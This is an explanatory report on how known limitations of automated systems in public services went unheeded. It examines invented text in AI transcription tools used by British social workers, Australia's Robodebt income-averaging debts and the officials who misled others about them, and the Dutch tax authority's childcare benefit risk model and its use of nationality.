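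In its model card for the speech recognition model Whisper, OpenAI warns of invented words and uneven accuracy and recommends against high-risk uses. The company adds in *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the card for a faster version, that invented text may be more common in languages with little training data, and it urges users to test the model in their own setting first. For a council, that would mean recording its staff talking to local residents and comparing the transcripts with the audio.

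Other companies distribute Whisper with weaker warnings. Microsoft writes in its AI model catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI advises against using it in those domains. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use", although it links to OpenAI's original card. A software company that picked the model from Microsoft's catalogue could believe in good faith that caution was enough.

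Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, quotes OpenAI's reply to criticism of Whisper. A spokesperson said that the company was working to reduce invented text and that its policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its own platform. For the version anyone can download and run themselves, the spokesperson pointed to a recommendation in the model card, not a prohibition.

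### Why a transcript can contain words nobody said

Whisper uses an encoder to convert sound into numbers and a decoder to write the text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the words already written. Clear speech determines most of these choices, but during a long pause, or while a television is on in the next room, the sound provides little information and the decoder produces whatever would plausibly come next. This is why "Thank you for watching!", a common way to end an online video, appears in transcripts of people who never said it.

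The best-known measurement of invented text in AI transcripts is now mainly of historical interest. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for clips where Whisper had added different words on each run, then checked them by hand. They found invented text in 1.4 per cent of the clips, and more often for speakers with aphasia, who pause longer. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38 per cent of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because they contained violence or made-up relationships and illnesses.

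The 1.4 per cent rate comes from clips that averaged ten seconds. An hour-long visit contains 360 stretches of that length, so at the same rate its transcript would contain about five invented passages. This helps explain why, according to an article in Fortune, a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected.

By December 2023 OpenAI had updated Whisper, which then invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips where it had done so before. Five other companies' services invented none on those clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not reveal recordings on which only a competitor's service would fail. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check seven models, including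 three from NVIDIA, on company earnings calls and found that all seven invented text.

Recent results depend heavily on the recordings used. Barański and colleagues chose calls on which the models disagreed. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, used recordings with no speech, so any words in the transcripts were errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two newer models rarely invented text on clean speech but did so far more often on noisy telephone calls. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports very low rates of invented text on standard English test recordings.

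| Source | Recordings and models | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews; Whisper in 2023 | 1.4% |
| Zolkepli | Room noise without speech; Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Difficult earnings calls; seven models | 21.4–43.8% |
| *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs* | Noisy telephone calls; two models | up to 20% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation* | English test recordings; eight models | 0.007–0.014% |

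None of these rates is for a home visit. A visit with a crying toddler and long silences would probably produce more invented text than a standard test, and much less than a recording of an empty room. Even at a hundredth of the 2023 rate, about one in twenty transcripts of hour-long visits would contain an invented passage. The rate may be higher for families who switch between languages. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation*, one model's rate rose from 0.007 per cent in English to 1.8 per cent when speakers mixed languages.

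Making a model less likely to invent words during silence can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that wrote words over only 16.7 per cent of the silent clips, but it caught just 41 per cent of the phrases spoken by people or a synthetic voice, compared with 70 per cent for the original. In social work, a missed phrase could be something a child said under her breath. A version retrained on both silence and speech did better on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

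### Which models the councils' products use

Products used in British social work include Magic Notes, made by Beam, and Microsoft Copilot. The government has also built its own tool, Minute. The London School of Economics reported that it was unclear which models councils were using, so a council's tool may not run on Whisper, and OpenAI's model card may not describe its faults. To find out, a council has to ask the vendor for the name and version of both the speech model and the language model, and ask again after updates. A vendor that builds on someone else's model may have little to pass on beyond the developer's published warnings.

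An AI tool can introduce errors when it summarises a conversation, even if it transcribes the speech perfectly. LSE researchers found that AI-generated case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and were more likely to omit or play down similar needs in women. A social worker would find this hard to catch, because every sentence in the summary of a woman's needs might be true.

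### What social workers found in their drafts

The fullest evidence on how councils use these tools comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, which published its study in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the others were with council managers and outside experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the results at a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, whose transcript is *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

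Many social workers liked the tools. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in conversations with families because they weren't typing on a laptop, and neurodivergent staff found the paperwork easier.

But even enthusiasts had seen errors. In the most serious example, a draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts named the wrong people, or focused on the weather and pets when what mattered was the intense arguments between a child's parents. One worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific". CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care, also lists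 mistakes with accents and dialects in its summary of the study. In health care, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar findings from the patients' organisation Healthwatch England.

Vendors and councils rely on the social worker to catch such errors. According to Bruff, this "human in the loop" principle came up throughout the interviews with industry, and social workers accepted the responsibility. But nobody had agreed on what checking involved. Some workers checked drafts line by line, which could take an hour and use up all the time the tool had saved. Others skimmed for glaring mistakes and pasted the text into the system within two minutes.

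No interviewee reported letting an error through, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. They may all have been sincere, since a worker who misses an invented sentence doesn't know she missed it. The interviews cannot show how often workers miss errors, and councils' evaluations mostly measure time saved. If a council still had the recordings, it could find out by comparing them with a sample of filed notes.

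Public support for the tools also depends on social workers checking the output. Slides from the CELCIS webinar describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave 1,127 carers one of three accounts of a care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, she used an AI tool and checked its summary. In the third, she used the tool but nobody checked the summary. Carers were broadly content with the checked summary and strongly disliked the unchecked one. The experiment did not test whether they would view a two-minute check differently from one that took an hour.

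### What one council told its staff

Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, uses Magic Notes throughout its social work service. Stephen Morgan, the service's director, told the CELCIS webinar that children's social workers there had been working nine unpaid hours a week and spending about a third of their time on administration. He first tried the tool in the adult protection team, partly because its legal duties made the work complex and partly because it had many vacancies. Staff reported saving "up to nine hours a week on average", so it is unclear whether nine was the average or the maximum. Morgan said he had not used the time saved to give anyone more cases.

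The council required 1,100 staff to take training but made the tool optional, and about 300 use it regularly. They must edit every note before copying it into the case system. This can catch errors before they enter the record, but its value depends on whether staff know what to look for. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended training on specific risks such as invented text and biased language, rather than general digital skills.

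Morgan's account of the council's data protection impact assessment suggests how such an assessment can omit a limitation. The council had to say whether it was collecting new data or using data differently, and it answered no because, in his view, the tool was "a Dictaphone and a typist". That comparison is a reasonable description of what happens to the data, but it is misleading about errors. A typist who can't make out a word leaves a gap or asks, while an AI tool may fill the gap with a fluent sentence. Magic Notes also lists the actions agreed in meetings, which requires it to select what matters.

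Starting with adult protection is in tension with OpenAI's advice about high-risk uses, if that advice applies to the product at all. Morgan could fairly answer that the tool writes a note and a human makes the decision. Some other councils ban the tools from safeguarding, statutory assessments and decisions about a person's mental capacity, and some police forces forbid them in joint meetings with social workers and children. A social worker who moves between councils, or between meetings, may have to follow different rules for the same software.

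Managers in Dumfries and Galloway also check that records are personal to the child and don't look as if AI had written them. This should discourage staff from pasting in drafts unread, but it may also remove the only sign to later readers that AI was used. The Ada Lovelace Institute instead wants AI-generated records to be visibly marked.

### After the note enters the file

Suppose the social worker had missed the invented passage about suicidal thoughts. A year later, a colleague who has never met the mother prepares a report for a child protection conference. She finds a dated note by a qualified social worker and copies the sentence into her summary of the family's history. A psychologist reads the summary and mentions the mother's "history of suicidal thoughts" in another report. The court now has three documents that seem to agree, although all three repeat the same invented statement.

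None of the later readers had the training or saw a warning, and nothing in the sentence would make them suspicious. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". But an invented sentence makes sense, so it can permanently change how a reader sees the person.

If the mother disputes the sentence, the recording may already be gone. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warned that some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*). Without the audio, a family court would have to choose between the mother's word and a professional's record. After a year, the social worker may mainly remember what she wrote down about the visit. Lefley added that the lack of audio could also help a parent who falsely denies an accurate note.

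Keeping every recording also has drawbacks, since these are intimate conversations and some children who have been through police interviews already dislike being recorded. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and families to agree on how long to keep the audio. Lefley thought it unrealistic to expect vendors to change their tools on their own initiative. In criminal cases, police and prosecutors already recognise in their joint procedures that keeping the original audio is important when AI transcribes it.

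## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was far simpler than the AI tools that write social workers' notes, because its core was a division sum. Australian officials designed it inside government and used it from 2015 to 2019 to compare the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their tax records, and to demand money from those who seemed to have earned more than they reported. The sum gave a wrong answer for most people whose income varied. Government policy staff had documented this flaw, and warned that the method conflicted with the law, months before the scheme began.

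Two inquiries have traced what happened to that warning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined the whole scheme and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC published its conclusions about the six in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), together with the Royal Commission's findings against them from a previously sealed chapter.

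### How income averaging created debts

Australian law required officials to assess a benefit recipient's earnings fortnight by fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only an annual total. Income averaging estimated each fortnight's earnings by dividing that total by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and goes on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears not to have reported A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned, the calculation would imply she should have received nothing. The government would ask her to repay A$6,500, although she was entitled to all of it.

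Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second. She said it was "really obvious" that officials had averaged her income over the whole year.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, looked for such people in government data for *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, he reported that among recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, compared with around 5 per cent of those on the unemployment benefit Newstart and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of the people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

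Whiteford had written about averaging in 2017, when he thought the benefits agency "couldn't possibly have done that". The method failed for people with irregular earnings, and many recipients were casual workers or students. Since 1980, governments had changed the law more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work.

### The warnings of 2014

The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Human Services had found 866,857 cases in which tax records did not match reported earnings, but it could investigate only about 30,000 a year because staff had to get information from recipients and employers. Averaging would let it pursue all of them and, by its own estimate, save A$1.2 billion.

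On 7 November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, told colleagues that the plan was flawed because averaging "does not accord with legislation". He wrote that the debts could be wrong in law and that he could not see how to defend them in court when Human Services had the power to ask employers for the real figures. He added that some debts would be too high and that the department could not let any of them "reach a tribunal". On 18 December a departmental lawyer added one sentence of legal advice, writing that debts calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". This advice was weaker than Mason's and gave no reasons.

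Social Services did not pass either warning to Human Services before Christmas. The NACC heard from one official who had found the plan laughable and another who had wanted to swear, but neither showed their reaction in meetings with Human Services. The failure to pass on the warnings looks like neglect, since Social Services had nothing to gain from the scheme and one of its managers, Murray Kimber, had told colleagues he would take the idea "off the table".

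Human Services was also guarded about sharing information. In October, a colleague of Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity, sent Social Services an analysis of the unmatched cases. Withnell complained that "now we have given away control of it!"

Human Services staff also calculated in December that averaging increased the debts by 13 per cent. They recorded on a checklist attached to a draft of the proposal that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was needed, but the NACC found no evidence that they had consulted a lawyer about the draft. In January they asked the department's lawyers three questions about sending people legal notices online and applying the result automatically if they didn't respond. The lawyers answered only those questions. Nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful, so their advice did not address it.

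### How averaging disappeared from the cabinet proposal

By mid-January 2015, Human Services had probably heard about the legal problem from Social Services. Its officials wrote in a brief for ministers that the scheme would need a policy change and "may also need change to legislation". They called the existing fortnightly assessment, which the law required, a "cumbersome process".

On 12 February the department sent a brief to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission concluded that the brief acknowledged that averaging required new legislation and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. The warning had reached Morrison, who would take the proposal to cabinet, by the time he authorised further work on it on 20 February.

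On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, her counterpart at Human Services, that her "bottom line" was no change to how officials calculated income without legislation. The next day Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He had references to averaging removed from the document and a statement added that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

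The NACC found that these changes were cosmetic and that Withnell, who knew the scheme depended on averaging, had intentionally misled Social Services. The proposal still included about 867,000 reviews over three years, roughly ten times the number staff could investigate by hand, and its savings were still based on averaging the income of everyone who failed to respond. Anyone who compared the number of reviews with the department's staffing could have seen that the proposal left something out.

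The NACC thought Withnell had probably acted out of exhaustion. Witnesses described Golightly as a bullying manager and said few subordinates dared bring her bad news. Withnell's lawyers argued that he had acted on her instructions, but the NACC thought it more likely that she had demanded a solution and left him to find one.

His deception only partly explains why cabinet never saw the warning. Several Social Services officials could tell from the documents that averaging was still central, and they kept objecting until about 24 March. Then they, or someone more senior, accepted or gave in to an argument from Human Services. For decades, that agency had averaged a person's income as a last resort, when a full investigation had failed to produce fortnightly figures. Human Services argued that averaging the income of people who didn't respond to a notice was the same in principle. In fact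 it was different, because the new scheme left out the investigation.

The warning was lost because one department lied and the other backed down. No vendor or trade secret was involved, but the department that wanted the scheme controlled how it was described, as a vendor usually does. To prevent this, the Royal Commission recommended that when officials circulate versions of a proposal to ministers, they attach any legal advice on whether it needs legislation. Under that rule, the lawyer's sentence would have reached cabinet even if every reference to averaging had been deleted from the proposal.

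### Debts without a deciding official

During a pilot in 2015, compliance officers applied averaging by hand to people who had not responded. In July, staff wrote in a draft brief for the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, that 60 per cent of people had not responded and that the department had raised debts against them from the tax data. Golightly decided that Campbell should not receive the brief, for reasons the NACC's account does not establish.

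Once the online system was ready, software did the averaging. No official looked at each case before a debt notice went out, so no official would have seen a warning on the screen. The person who received the notice had to spot the error and prove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Mason had also anticipated this in 2014, advising that the plan did not make clear whether people would learn that their debt came from an averaged figure that might be too high.

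Late in 2015 the government decided to extend the scheme to more years of income. Kimber, a well-informed colleague of Wilson's, asked her whether they should warn the minister, by then Christian Porter, that it might need legislation. Wilson told him they should not, because "the Government wants to do it", and she stopped the warning without investigating it. She maintained that she had still believed the scheme did not use averaging. The NACC rejected this, partly because Kimber's question had given her a reason to check.

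Frontline staff objected as well. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government that set up the inquiry accused its predecessors of dismissing or ignoring concerns that public servants and others had raised "over and over again". That is a political opponent's summary, but it fits two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, one for "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when the agency designs new programmes, and one for a process by which managers review and answer staff feedback. Officers who understood the problem could not use their own judgment to correct individual cases, as a judge can with a COMPAS score, because the scheme was built to run without it.

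### What Social Services told the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, including suggestions that it was unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative. The inquiry gave Social Services an obvious occasion to hand over its 2014 advice.

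Instead, Wilson asked for new advice on whether averaging was allowed as a last resort. The advice arrived on 24 January and reassured her. The Royal Commission later found that it was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced its conclusion.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. At 11 am on 23 February an official circulated a draft reply that referred to both the 2014 and the 2017 advice. The reply sent at 4.21 pm included only the 2017 advice. For a long time investigators could not work out what had happened between the two versions, because nobody remembered. When Wilson was shown the emails, she conceded that she had probably made the change or ordered it.

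The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically for the earlier advice. Social Services supplied it on 1 March, with an explanation that made it look irrelevant. In a first draft, staff admitted they did not know whether their department had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or Human Services had changed it later. In the final version, they wrote that Human Services had taken the concerns "into account and made adjustments", and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. Catherine Halbert, a manager who had not been involved when the proposal was revised, suggested the claim about adjustments, possibly after misreading old emails. The NACC concluded that Wilson knew the explanation was misleading when she approved it and intended to mislead the Ombudsman.

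In an appendix to a draft report dated 10 March 2017, the Ombudsman's lawyers nevertheless described exactly how averaging worked, listed its faults and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the NACC calls the removal unexplained. In April the Ombudsman publicly reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed.

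The Ombudsman's office reached the right conclusion despite Wilson's deception, but left that conclusion out of its published report. The deception was therefore a less important cause than it first appears. A public servant or journalist who read the report would have taken it as evidence that the doubts of 2014 and 2016 had been settled.

### The PwC review

While the Ombudsman was investigating, Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to review its compliance work. The contract, which began on 15 February 2017, was worth A$853,859 before tax and required a final report. PwC's outline of the work included a question about the legal basis of the department's rules. But according to the NACC, the work did not cover the accuracy of debts based on averaging.

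PwC's team sat near Golightly's staff, and their tasks changed as the department's needs did. By March the department mainly needed money, because the scheme was falling short of its savings targets. After a conversation with a Human Services official, one PwC partner wrote to another that the department seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding". The consultants developed ways to select people who were more likely to owe money, and by 10 April they had a draft report. They were also preparing slides for the minister's office. Golightly edited the slides in detail, with suggestions about deadlines, savings and presentation.

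PwC never delivered the final report. The Royal Commission found that the report was substantially complete when Campbell told a PwC employee around June not to provide it, and that the department paid the rest of the fee anyway. It also found that she wanted to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The NACC required PwC to produce any record of an instruction or decision not to finish the report. PwC sent eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction or decision, and the NACC cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct.

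The missing report probably did not warn about averaging, given the limits of the review, though its loss would be serious if it did. The department paid PwC for about four months to improve a debt scheme without asking it to check whether the debts were right. That omission is better documented than the alleged instruction, and it probably did more to keep a warning out of PwC's work.

### Tribunal rulings and the Solicitor-General's advice

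People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases at the first level of appeal, yet the scheme continued. Each ruling went to the department that had lost the case, giving it a written warning from an independent decision-maker.

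The Royal Commission's proposals suggest why the tribunal's rulings against the department had so little effect. The Commission recommended that both departments have systems to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions where people can easily find them. Without publication, a person with the same kind of debt could not learn that someone else had won. The proposals suggest that officials neglected the rulings, although a department that keeps losing on the same question has good reason to investigate without being told to.

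In 2018 Renee Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as head of Human Services, asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Musolino dishonestly overstated the arguments that it was lawful, and that in 2017 she had held back advice because she thought senior executives would not want it. The NACC decided that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

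In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were contrary to social security law. Mason had written essentially the same thing almost five years earlier, but this advice came from one of the government's most senior lawyers. Meanwhile, Amato was challenging her debt in the Federal Court, and her case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

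### Where the two inquiries differ

Both inquiries concluded that officials had deliberately misled others about averaging. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes Holmes's dismay at the "dishonesty and collusion" that concealed the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The NACC confirmed only some of this.

The inquiries disagree about whom Withnell meant to deceive. The Royal Commission concluded that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee. The NACC found that he had intentionally misled Social Services, but thought it possible that by late February 2015 colleagues had persuaded him the scheme needed no new legislation. If so, he did not mean to hide a legal problem from cabinet.

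The NACC agreed that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in writing. It did not accept that she had also done so at their first meeting, in January 2017, because that meeting was only meant to settle the scope of the inquiry. It also did not find that she had deliberately withheld the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice. She isn't a lawyer, and the NACC thought she had probably not considered whether the instructions mattered.

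The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, against whom the Royal Commission had made these findings:

- Morrison knew that averaging conflicted with the law as it stood, and took no step to ensure that the departments prepared the legislative changes he had agreed to.
- Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee. In January 2017 she also stopped her staff from responding to a request for legal advice, and later she stopped PwC's report.
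- Halbert knowingly misled the Ombudsman.
- Musolino gave dishonest legal advice in 2018, and dishonestly failed to give any in 2017.

SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that he had been cleared of misleading cabinet and that the report supported his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging. This practice existed, but as a last resort after an investigation.

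The inquiries differ mainly on what people knew and intended, and less on what happened to the documents. The NACC also had a narrower task: deciding whether six people had behaved corruptly at particular moments. It questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings, and decided on the balance of probabilities, with caution because the allegations were serious. It cleared Morrison and Campbell of corruption, but that is not a finding that they dealt with the warnings properly.

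The NACC's investigation will not lead to any prosecutions. Withnell and Wilson made important admissions during it, but a criminal court could not use these against them, and the NACC considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### Repayments and compensation

The government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The larger number presumably includes people who were issued a debt but had not paid it. In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging and to repay what it had collected.

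An early class action settled for A$112 million, an amount that did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. Lawyers reopened the case, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each. It put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Human Services had hoped the scheme would save A$1.2 billion.

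The money was still in litigation in August, when the company that funded the class action went to an appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September parliament passed a law on the settlement payments (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). The compensation would be exempt from tax and would not count as income when officials assess recipients' benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

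## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority, used a risk model on benefit claims for more than six years before anyone in the department properly examined whom it was selecting. The department's own staff had built the model. The strongest internal warning in those years, a legal memo of March 2017, was about the department's fraud investigations into whole groups of parents, not the model.

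Parents in the Netherlands pay for daycare and claim part of the cost back, up to 96 per cent if their income is low. Toeslagen pays the benefit in advance and corrects the amount later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Toeslagen falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the repayments it demanded could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Some families were evicted, and some couples divorced.

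### The model and the group investigations

In its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, Amnesty presented the false accusations as a result of the algorithm. Amnesty was more careful in the report itself, calling the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal, and did not claim that all the harm came from it.

Much of the harm came from group investigations. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to look for "facilitators", people or businesses that organised benefit fraud. If the team suspected a childcare agency, Toeslagen could review the claims of all the parents who used it. In the best-known case, CAF 11 or "Hawaii", Toeslagen stopped the benefits of parents who had used an agency in Eindhoven.

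Any review was dangerous because, until October 2019, reviewers could reject a whole claim if a document was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Suppose a mother's daycare cost €12,500 a year, of which the state paid €12,000, and she paid €450 of the remaining €500. The missing €50 could leave her with a debt of €12,000. If Toeslagen regarded a parent as a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it also labelled her by default as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred her from a personal repayment plan.

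### How the model chose claims

When parliament asked to see the model, State Secretary for Finance Alexandra van Huffelen (2021) replied in a letter of 26 November that she could not turn the software into readable documents, and instead described how it had worked.

In 2013 staff chose facts about applicants and their childcare or housing to use as indicators. They trained the model on claims that reviewers had found correct or incorrect. Some of the first examples came from the forerunner of a register of fraud signals, as Van Huffelen (2021) disclosed in a second letter in December. The model calculated which facts were more common among the incorrect claims and gave those facts more weight. For instance, if errors were more frequent when the daycare was over ten kilometres from home, the model rated claims with that distance as riskier. Staff kept retraining the model on newly reviewed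 claims, including some they had picked at random.

Each month, before Toeslagen paid out, the model scored draft decisions on childcare and rent benefit from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent were below 0.2. Software removed claims that staff had recently checked or that were under appeal, and reviewers received as many of the highest-scoring remaining claims as they had time for. An employee later put this number at 100 a month, but the model selected about 26,000 childcare claims in all, or roughly 370 a month.

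Reviewers then asked for documents and checked the claim against the legal requirements. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Amnesty wrote that selection led to the suspension of benefits, but according to Van Huffelen, people who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested.

The training examples had a weakness that none of the published accounts from those years describes. The model was supposed to predict errors in claims, but it actually predicted whether a reviewer would reject or reduce a claim. In a later sample of 100 childcare claims that reviewers had stopped after the model selected them, reviewers had written to 92 of the parents for information. Eighty-eight did not reply in full, and only six of those got the reminder that the law required before Toeslagen could stop a benefit. Some of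 these parents may have been entitled to the full benefit and missed a letter. Once their claims went back into the model as "incorrect", it would have rated similar parents as riskier.

### Nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had included the indicator partly because a gang had recently committed fraud by claiming benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because they believed foreign applicants made more mistakes.

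The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. On the scorecard for May 2018, an applicant received either 8 points or −1 for nationality. The 8 was presumably for non-Dutch applicants, since the department's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk. She added that nationality alone could never produce a high score.

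Toeslagen removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict incorrect claims. Retraining had reduced the weight of nationality over the years, which fits poorly with Amnesty's description of a self-learning "discriminatory loop". But removing the indicator barely changed who was selected. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from 2022, reports that 21 per cent of the childcare applicants selected between 2015 and 2019 were not Dutch. The share was the same among the 1,000 highest scores in a month of 2019, after the indicator had been removed.

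| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median time since citizen service number was activated | 2 years | 28 years |

The last row helps explain why. Newcomers get a citizen service number when they register in the country, so a recent number often belongs to a recent immigrant. The department described this indicator as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Low income also explains part of the pattern, because poorer parents receive larger benefits and so risk larger repayments.

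### What reviewers could see

Amnesty correctly found that reviewers did not know why the model had flagged a case. The tax authority told the regulator in writing that "the employee handling the case does not know why the system selects" it, and Van Huffelen added that reviewers did not see the score either. All of these sources rely on what the tax authority said about itself, but the authority had little reason to invent such an unflattering detail.

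One argument for hiding a score is that a reviewer who doesn't know it can't anchor on it, as probation officers may have done with OxRec's label. Van Huffelen did not give this as the reason, however. Toeslagen's system also filed the selected claims under the heading "high risk", so reviewers may have known that something was supposed to be wrong with a claim without knowing what.

Reviewers who did not know why a claim had been selected could not discount a weak reason. A reviewer who learned that a claim had been selected mainly because the mother was single, poor and new to the country might have checked it more cautiously, and could have told the mother what the problem was. Instead, reviewers had to look for any error, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any error could be enough for the mother to lose the whole benefit. In 2021 Toeslagen tested a different model on 500 rent benefit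 claims, and in that test reviewers knew why each claim had been selected and told the claimant.

### What anyone had written down about the model

The tax authority found more than 70 documents about the model when parliament asked for them. Most were work instructions and descriptions of data sources. The table lists the known occasions when someone questioned or assessed the model's selections.

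| Date | Who | What they recorded or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Deputy national ombudsman | Questioned the nationality indicator; concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice | Toeslagen kept the indicator for five more years |
| 2018 | Toeslagen | Began to review the model's purpose and overall results | It did not carry this through until late 2019 |
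| November 2019 | Toeslagen, for an outside advisory committee | Compared the 1,000 highest scores with all other claims | It stopped running the model that month, to free staff for complaints and appeals |
| July 2020 | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory | Toeslagen abandoned the model for good that month |
| March 2021 | Toeslagen's management | Adopted a data protection assessment of the model | The model was already out of use |

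The failure therefore lies mainly at the first stage, documenting limitations. Toeslagen regularly evaluated whether the model worked technically, how reviewers handled the claims and how much money the checks brought in, but not whether the model was selecting the right people. Nobody documented how staff trained the model before March 2016. The tax authority said the model had used nationality since 2013, but the regulator could not independently confirm this for the period before March 2016. The 2022 analysis had no usable data for 2013 and could not recover the applicants' characteristics for 2014.

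Van Huffelen cited inexperience, saying that in 2013 the department knew little about such models and had no professional structure for checking them. That may explain why nobody wrote an assessment at the start. It is a weaker excuse for the following years, because the deputy ombudsman had already identified the right question, and counting the selected applicants by nationality would have answered much of it.

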